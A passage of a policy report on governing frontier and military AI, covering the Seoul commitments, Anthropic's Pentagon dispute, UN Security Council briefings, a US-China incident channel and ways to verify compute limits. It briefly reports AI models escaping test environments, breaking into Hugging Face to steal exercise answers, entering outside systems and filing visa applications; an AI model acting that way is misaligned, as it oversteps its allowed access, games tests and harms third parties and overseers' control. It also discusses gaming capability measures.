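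Companies have had easier access to the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in The Hague in February 2023, bringing ministers together with executives, researchers and campaigners. Nearly 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. About as many supported a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were among those that declined.

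Governments risked little by admitting companies because the summits create no law. Companies joined the discussions, but only states endorsed the texts, so a company that spoke in favour of human control took on no duty to build it into a product. The falling number of signatures also suggests that admitting companies does little to keep states united once the large military powers lose interest.

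### Expertise, capture and unequal access

The practical case for admitting companies to talks is that they know how the technology works and who repairs it when it fails. Many of the organisations kept out of the UN cyber talks respond to attacks on hospitals or run parts of the internet. The dispute over intrusion software is the best evidence that such knowledge improves the wording of an agreement.

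The security specialists who helped to correct the Wassenaar wording attended as members of the American delegation, not as observers. A state can put anyone on its own delegation and no other state can object, so a government with a large technology industry can bring in experts without risking an accreditation veto. A government without one has to rely on observers for expertise, and Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that blocking them widens the gap between rich and poor states. If Russia wanted to reduce Western companies' influence, its objections may have had the opposite effect, by leaving that influence to the delegations that can already call on those companies.

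Open talks also favour participants with more money. Microsoft can pay staff to follow UN diplomacy full time, while a small security firm in Nairobi or Dhaka may not be able to send anyone to a week of meetings in New York. Hakmeh and Kaspar want supportive governments to pay for participation from poorer countries. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, also asked for meaningful civil society participation in the autonomous-weapons talks. They did not ask for the same for arms companies, whose interests are very different.

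Opponents of including companies worry that they will bend the rules in their own favour. The worry is reasonable, since American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist to attend the naval talks of 1927. But observers cannot vote, and excluding companies would not stop them from lobbying their own governments at home to weaken a treaty, where other delegations will not see it. Requiring companies to submit their proposals in public would at least let others respond.

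Capture is a more serious danger with codes, because companies share control over them. Companies hold a third of the seats on ICoCA's board and pay part of its costs, but governments and civil society groups hold the rest and can outvote them. The Tech Accord has no outside members, so its signatories judge their own compliance.

The chemical industry's experience offers some evidence, and the contractors' code a little, that companies comply better with rules they helped to write. In both cases governments also put some of the companies' business at risk, such as export sales or guard contracts. Governments are also the main buyers of autonomous weapons, so they could require testing and human control in their purchase contracts without waiting for agreement in Geneva. However, governments that want fewer limits on their own forces are unlikely to do this.

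## What AI companies have promised and asked of governments

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made public promises about safety since 2023. They have also asked governments for rules, and one has sued the US Defense Department over how the military may use its product.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, along with Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Four more companies joined later. Each signatory promised to:

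- assess its models for severe risks before and during use
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without safeguards
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if safeguards could not do so
- publish a framework covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The companies chose their own thresholds, and no outside body checked whether they kept to them. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. xAI brought a draft to the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for a final version, and published one in August.

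SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the Seoul commitments were much less demanding than SaferAI's criteria. The scores are also based only on the written frameworks and don't measure what the companies did.

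The clearest accusation of a breach concerned Google. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report, which followed weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it had kept them, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

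Before the Seoul summit, Anthropic had already made a promise like the fourth one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not show adequate safeguards before a model crossed a capability threshold. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment, as Sofi (2026) describes in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*. The new version adds regular risk reports, outside review in high-risk cases and a list of safety goals on which Anthropic will publicly grade itself. The company calls these goals ambitious but non-binding.

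Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A cautious company that stops while others continue loses influence over the technology and leaves less cautious companies to set the pace. DNA manufacturers that screen their orders complain of the same disadvantage.

Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had made a similar promise in Seoul, agreeing not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. Kaplan's explanation makes sense only if Anthropic doubted that these companies would keep their promise, or thought the risk thresholds they chose for themselves were too loose to matter.

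The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, wrote that "if the core problem is collective action, Anthropic should push for stronger regulation," and found that the company's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for. Sofi argued more broadly that companies' internal safety arrangements would not survive competition without outside oversight. Anthropic's case supports him, because the company withdrew its commitment to pause when stopping would have put it at a disadvantage to its competitors, which was the situation the commitment was meant for.

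### What California and the European Union made binding

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most capable models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Between them, the two laws cover much of what companies had promised in Seoul:

| Promise | California | European Union |
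|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Required of the largest developers | Companies that follow the EU's code of practice write one and give it to the regulator |
| Keep to it | Required, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Companies must assess and reduce severe risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
| Report serious incidents | Required, normally within 15 days | Required |
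| Stop if safeguards fall short | Not required | No automatic duty, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

California law largely lets a developer decide what goes in its framework. The developer may weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have held Anthropic to its commitment to pause. The EU's duty to reduce risk goes further because a regulator can judge whether the company has done enough.

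Sofi notes that New York will add similar duties in 2027, but he complains that none of these laws specifically covers the tests companies run to see whether their models could help someone make a weapon. His complaint is fair to California's law, which doesn't prescribe such tests, but it understates the EU's code of practice, which names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and asks for reports on them. However, companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show in another way that they comply with the Act.

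### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract and became the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. Its terms ruled out using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

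In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth and President Trump announced on social media that the government would drop the company. OpenAI soon reached an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

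On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude "a significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department. According to Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, governments more often apply this label to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive it.

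The government had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the case turned largely on the wording of the two laws:

- One law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that openly enforcing contract terms in good faith did not fit that definition.
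- The other law covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled, by two votes to one, that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks.

The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the question under the second law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that the company would alter Claude to block missions the Pentagon considered lawful. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate", listed next to "sabotage", should mean deception, and that the majority had let the government blacklist any contractor whose honest restrictions it disliked.

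The courts also disagreed over motive. Lin found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its criticism, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The appeals court found that the contract dispute led to the designation, since the Pentagon had kept buying from Anthropic during the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

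The dispute suggests that a supplier can keep its own product out of a use it opposes, but cannot restrain a state that has other suppliers. Anthropic kept both limits and lost the customer. A smaller company might have given in, but Anthropic could afford the loss. The appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion after the exclusion.

The ruling also makes such limits riskier for other contractors. National Law Review points out that the same reasoning could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a supplier's ability to update its software or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Congress could write limits like Anthropic's into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

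### Three executives at the Security Council

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise. Anthropic then disclosed that versions of Claude had entered outside systems during tests. France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) that he called in the heads of both companies because these accidents happened after the companies had promised to make their models safer.

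Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face addressed the Council on 23 September. Amodei made the most specific requests: agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better evaluation and verification, and an international system for reporting serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). He also promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make sure each release was safe, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). This resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it covers releases rather than development and lets the company judge what is necessary.

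Altman asked for a principle more than an institution. He said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", in remarks reported in The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted governments accountable to their people to shape those decisions, and rival countries to cooperate as they had on earlier technologies.

Delangue asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. He thought the biggest danger was a gap in power between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He also defended open models. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council on Risks of Unchecked AI Power* (2026) reports his argument that attacks may increasingly come from closed systems while defenders rely on open tools. His company had used AI to defend itself in July, and its business depends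 on sharing open models.

A ban on using AI to make biological weapons might be the easiest of these requests to grant, and would add the least to existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making the weapons by any means, and Resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw private attempts to make them. A new agreement would matter only if it placed duties on AI developers, such as testing whether models can help make these weapons before releasing them. Amodei's other requests come closer to imposing such duties.

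### The American refusal and China's position

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. But he also said that Americans' elected representatives would legislate for them and that other countries should do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. Trump, however, had said the day before that he would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and Congress had not passed a law on frontier models.

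China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted technology giants to "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public". He also accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that at a second Council debate, on 24 November, he called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology and warned against stretching the idea of national security. China is subject to American chip controls, so it has a strong interest in a forum that might criticise them. Accepting foreign inspection of Chinese AI companies would be a bigger concession than supporting UN governance alone, and Fu did not offer it in either speech.

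António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the November debate that accountability "must also reach the companies that build these systems". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, industries that earned trust because governments held them to account. Governments did that mainly through national regulators, so a UN framework would still need national laws to reach companies.

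### The US–China incident channel

Two days after the September meeting, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, ended a summit in Washington with a more modest agreement: their governments would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. The White House describes the dialogue as being about "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

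Companies have no formal place in the arrangement. China's foreign ministry calls it an "intergovernmental dialogue", and The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* names private-sector involvement as a missing element. Yet the channel depends on companies for its information. If an AI agent escapes from a test in California and enters a Chinese hospital's network, a warning has to pass through four steps:

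1. The company notices what its agent has done.
2. It tells the US government.
3. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report.
4. They alert Beijing.

The summit dealt only with notification between the two governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both would first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying the other side.

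No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Two bills that would change this had not passed by early December. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that companies use only internally, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues. The United States had a similar gap after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, because its rules for chemical companies came late.

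In October a White House working group said that reporting incidents was a national security duty, not a choice. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* mentions no way of checking compliance and no penalty for failing to report. It does report that Anthropic came forward to tell the State Department that a test model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August, and one more in May. The department processed none of them. The incident was embarrassing but harmless, and a company might hesitate longer to report one that could expose it to lawsuits.

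China's government has more power over its companies, but Delo says that power is scattered among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. The American testing centre is small, with an annual budget of $15 million compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Companies do most of that testing, so they would have to supply much of what the governments exchanged. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, but their governments still disagreed over chips.

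### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed a short accord on AI safety with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board follow up on any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

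Unlike the Seoul text, the accord calls for an auditor from outside the company. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standard they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". Buyers made the security contractors' code effective, and a government could likewise help make the AI accord work by buying only from companies that had passed an audit.

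### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

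Their suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the pieces that actually follow had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a passage has four pieces, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely pieces. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid models with a perplexity below a certain figure unless they had safeguards.

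Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose. It is a single number that takes little compute to calculate and tends to fall steadily as developers train larger models on more text.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

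The first and third objections are connected. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. This can make it much better at writing software or breaking into computers without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a company at the perplexity limit would put more effort into this later training. SALT I had a similar weakness because it capped launchers but let the number of warheads rise.

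A limit based on perplexity could be simple to game. A developer could train a model to predict badly on the kind of text used in the test, or give a weaker model better tools. Secret test passages would help with the first trick but not the second. The objections to perplexity as the only measure are strong, but they don't rule out limits that combine it with tests of particular abilities. Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI, but anyone can check this argument without trusting either company. Whatever the measure, someone outside the companies would also have to verify the results.

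### Antitrust limits on company agreements

American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on such limits among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to hold back their products is a classic example. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

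On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Executives can say similar things in public without having agreed on anything, so the subscribers will need evidence of an understanding between the companies. Private talks would be more relevant, and OpenAI representatives had told reporters that they had spoken with companies including Anthropic and Google about pausing development (Associated Press, *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026).

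Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption for safety could also protect agreements to keep prices high or newcomers out. But without guidance, a careful company lawyer might advise against the meetings that the White House accord calls for. The reactor vendors handled the problem by having a competition lawyer at every meeting, but they were agreeing on principles for sales, not on limits to their reactors' performance.

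Companies face much less antitrust risk when they ask for a law together, because American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the law would hurt competitors.

### What the companies stand to gain

Calls for regulation can also be good for business, partly because rules can burden small competitors more than large ones. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight before the midterm elections and the companies' expected share sales. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction distracted from present harms, including the military use of AI to kill people.

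In response, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a call to stop the race, had little reason to help its share sale. Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?* quotes him as writing that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and "This is not a marketing stunt." He thought Anthropic understood the danger but was racing anyway because it trusted nobody else to be responsible.

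A company can be both sincerely afraid and self-interested, so its conduct on specific rules is better evidence than its speeches. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed and gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation. It also gave up Pentagon business rather than drop its limits on military use. But it withdrew its pause when keeping it would have meant falling behind. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, and Brockman, who signed the November proposal, helped fund a political group that fought New York's AI law.

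Both companies therefore probably want rules, but mainly ones that apply to their competitors too. The chemical manufacturers wanted much the same in 1991, and governments got a better treaty by accepting part of their proposal. AI companies have so far made their requests to an administration that prefers voluntary promises. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, its members can ask the companies to support a specific bill, including the parts that would cost the companies money.

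## Checking limits on AI development in privately owned data centres

If two governments agreed to limit AI development, companies would own most of the buildings and machines that needed checking. Inspectors can estimate how much compute a data centre delivers, but they cannot tell how capable a model is by looking at the site. Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

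Some domestic rules already rely on such counts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, told developers to report training runs above 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that these rules depend on figures the companies report themselves. A government can accept that at home, where it can demand a company's records and fine it for lying, but a foreign rival has neither power over that company.

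### From the treaty to the company

Daley, in War on the Rocks, uses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China as a test case. The two countries would declare every training run above a threshold in advance and ban undeclared, unmonitored runs above it. Both could continue developing AI, and each would get advance warning of what the other was about to train. That warning is useful if both expect the competition to continue and neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

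The agreement would bind only the two states, so each would need a law covering its AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters. The United States has no such law. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the rules for frontier AI, reports that the bills in Congress on audits, incident reports and testing before release have yet to pass. Some American states have gone further, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but a yearly audit would not give notice before a training run begins. If the law were delayed as long as the American rules for chemical companies were, several generations of models would go undeclared.

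Once the laws were in force, a company would declare what chips it has and what it uses them for. Baker and colleagues consider the list of chips much less sensitive than their use, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The declaration of use would cover the model's parameters, training data and code, which are most of what an AI company has to protect. They therefore want that information to stay inside equipment that both sides trust, which would release little more than the result of the check.

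In Daley's example, companies also have to keep computer records that show any tampering. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments compares these records with inventories of chips and other evidence. If they don't match, the secretariat can ask for managed access to the site.

### The size of a large run

Suppose the threshold is 10^27 operations. A modern AI chip might deliver 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so:

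chips needed = 10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 290,000

Each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, so the run needs about 400 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized gas-fired power station. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost almost $9 billion. A project of that size needs heavy power lines and cooling plant that satellites can photograph, and it involves electricity companies, builders and banks.

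Smaller runs are harder to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a site with more than 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. The table applies those estimates to 100-day runs on the same chips:

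| Operations in the run | Chips | Power | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 MW | Very good |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW | Good |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW | Uncertain |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW | Uncertain to poor |
| 10^22 | 3 | 4 kW | Poor |

The choice of threshold therefore largely determines how intrusive the checks must be, and proposed agreements differ widely on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap training at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The other four do not specify a number. Checks must also establish what a data centre's chips are doing, which is harder than finding the data centre.

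### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of the operations needed for a given level of ability falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 290,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in four years, at a site drawing 5 megawatts. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer design behind today's language models cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of seven.

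The compute used in the largest training runs has been doubling about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of ordinary models, while the models just below it become more capable. The EU's law allows the threshold to change but contains no formula for changing it.

Other developments weaken the threshold in different ways:

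- **Runs across several sites.** A company can link data centres, which reduces the power drawn at each. Baker and colleagues would count all the chips under one owner's control as a single cluster, wherever they are. That works if ownership records are accurate. When several firms or countries share a run, inspectors also have to decide who was responsible for declaring it.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Much of this later training consists of a model generating attempts at a task, which looks a lot like serving customers. A rule that counted only the initial training on text would miss it.
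- **Open-weight models.** By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10^24 operations to train, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. No treaty can recall those copies.

Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed compute limit can contain an AI ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. A declaration threshold can support this for some years if somebody keeps adjusting it, but it is much less suited to blocking an ability permanently.

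### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four parts. They must confirm that a declared run happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large centre is missing from the declarations. The researchers then describe six largely independent ways to gather the evidence, which they call layers:

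| Layer | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which model, data and code a chip used, in a record signed by the chip | Limited versions exist, but current chips are unlikely to be secure enough |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Partial versions could fit existing sites, but the strongest need redesigned hardware |
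| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Whether a site did more work than it declared | The sensors can be simple, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know about a violation | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Well established, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | Already in use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

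The study gives no dates for when the technical layers might be ready. Scher and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that good security mechanisms on chips would take two to five years, with weaker versions possible in months. More than a year after that estimate appeared, they knew of no significant progress.

Money is one reason. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at the prices Baker and colleagues use. In 2024, one of the main lines of research on monitoring devices received $4.1 million in grants. Britain's AI Security Institute has, however, worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot that used chip security features to run confidential safety tests.

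Some newer research avoids altering the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world. Recording at this one place would cover a whole cluster, and the two sides would not have to trust the same processor. Inspectors would still need another method to establish what the computers had done with the data.

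Sensors allow a form of bookkeeping similar to nuclear material accountancy, with a similar weakness. Suppose inspectors can use them to account for a site's computation to within 5%. At the 290,000-chip site, the unexplained part of a 100-day run could be as large as 5 × 10^25 operations. That is a twentieth of the threshold in the example, so inspectors could tolerate it. Under a treaty that banned runs above 10^24 operations, the same error would be fifty times the limit.

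The layers that rely on people are the most practical at short notice. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a secret project of that size would have many possible whistleblowers. But a government could choose a small, loyal staff. AI is also taking over more of the engineering, and as that continues, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

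A system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. A state that wanted to cheat would hide the data centre, so its risk of discovery would be 30%. If a whistleblower programme had an independent 50% chance of exposing the site, that risk would rise to 65%. Several imperfect layers might therefore deter a state that would risk any one of them.

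### When the records do not match

Most discrepancies would probably have innocent causes, such as a faulty sensor or a late form. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, and only then demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties.

A 100-day training run leaves little time to investigate a discrepancy. If one appeared on day 20, and the explanation and the visit took three weeks each, the inspectors would finish on day 62, with more than half of the run complete. The two governments would therefore need to set deadlines in advance, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections. They would also need to be willing to request inspections, and the convention's members have never requested a challenge inspection.

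Inspectors would then have to decide whether a company had acted alone. A cloud provider or host government should usually notice a violation on its own territory before foreigners do, so Baker and colleagues would treat a prompt report as evidence against its involvement and a failure to report as evidence for it. This resembles the general rule that a state is responsible if it fails to take reasonable steps against private conduct. If the state was responsible, the other side could stop complying, impose sanctions or restrict exports. The joint secretariat could report the violation but would have no power to end it.

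### The MIRI draft treaty

The agreement by Scher and colleagues is far stricter than one that only requires declarations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades:

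- It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, had already exceeded threefold.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and may use only listed techniques.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty may not exceed 10^23 operations.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility within 120 days.
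- Governments must restrict research that would make AI training more efficient or the treaty harder to verify.

MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. That many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no hobbyists. But inspectors would have to find clusters as small as 17 chips as well as sites with hundreds of thousands, which the draft acknowledges would be challenging. The ban on research is meant to prevent efficiency gains that would make even such small clusters dangerous.

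The draft places duties on states, which must apply them to companies. Each member promises not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the 1998 American law on chemical weapons and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the United States joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Companies could keep their large data centres and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. If the American government needed to take the chips, it could use eminent domain and pay compensation.

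A company could still try to train a model in a country outside the treaty. The draft deals with this by having members normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to such countries.

Companies already accept permanent government inspectors in some industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without federal inspectors present. But those inspectors work for the company's own government. Under the draft treaty, both American and Chinese inspectors would have to be at the site and approve a monitored run in writing. The company would first have to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to its training code and data, whereas the dye maker inspected under the Chemical Weapons Convention does not have to name its product.

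The draft would address the slowness of export-control lists by allowing the head of its technical body to change a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. After that, the change would need approval from a council initially made up of the United States and China, and either could block it.

Scher and colleagues' technical assumptions are quickly becoming outdated. They focused on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. If he is right, inspectors would also have to check what existing models are working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting new training.

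They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for the proposed treaty and suggest starting with transparency measures. An agreement to declare large training runs would be a natural early step, and would also be useful to governments that do not share MIRI's view of the danger.

### Better checks and exposed secrets

Daley doubts that better technology will solve the problem, because improving one part of verification can make another part worse. Records that prove a run stayed below a threshold may also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its shortages are and which sites do national-security work. A series of harmless-looking reports could show the pace of a company's experiments. AI would help inspectors detect violations, but it would also help them infer such secrets, including from data they had stored years earlier. If inspectors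 received less information to protect these secrets, domestic opponents of the agreement could point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more inspections.

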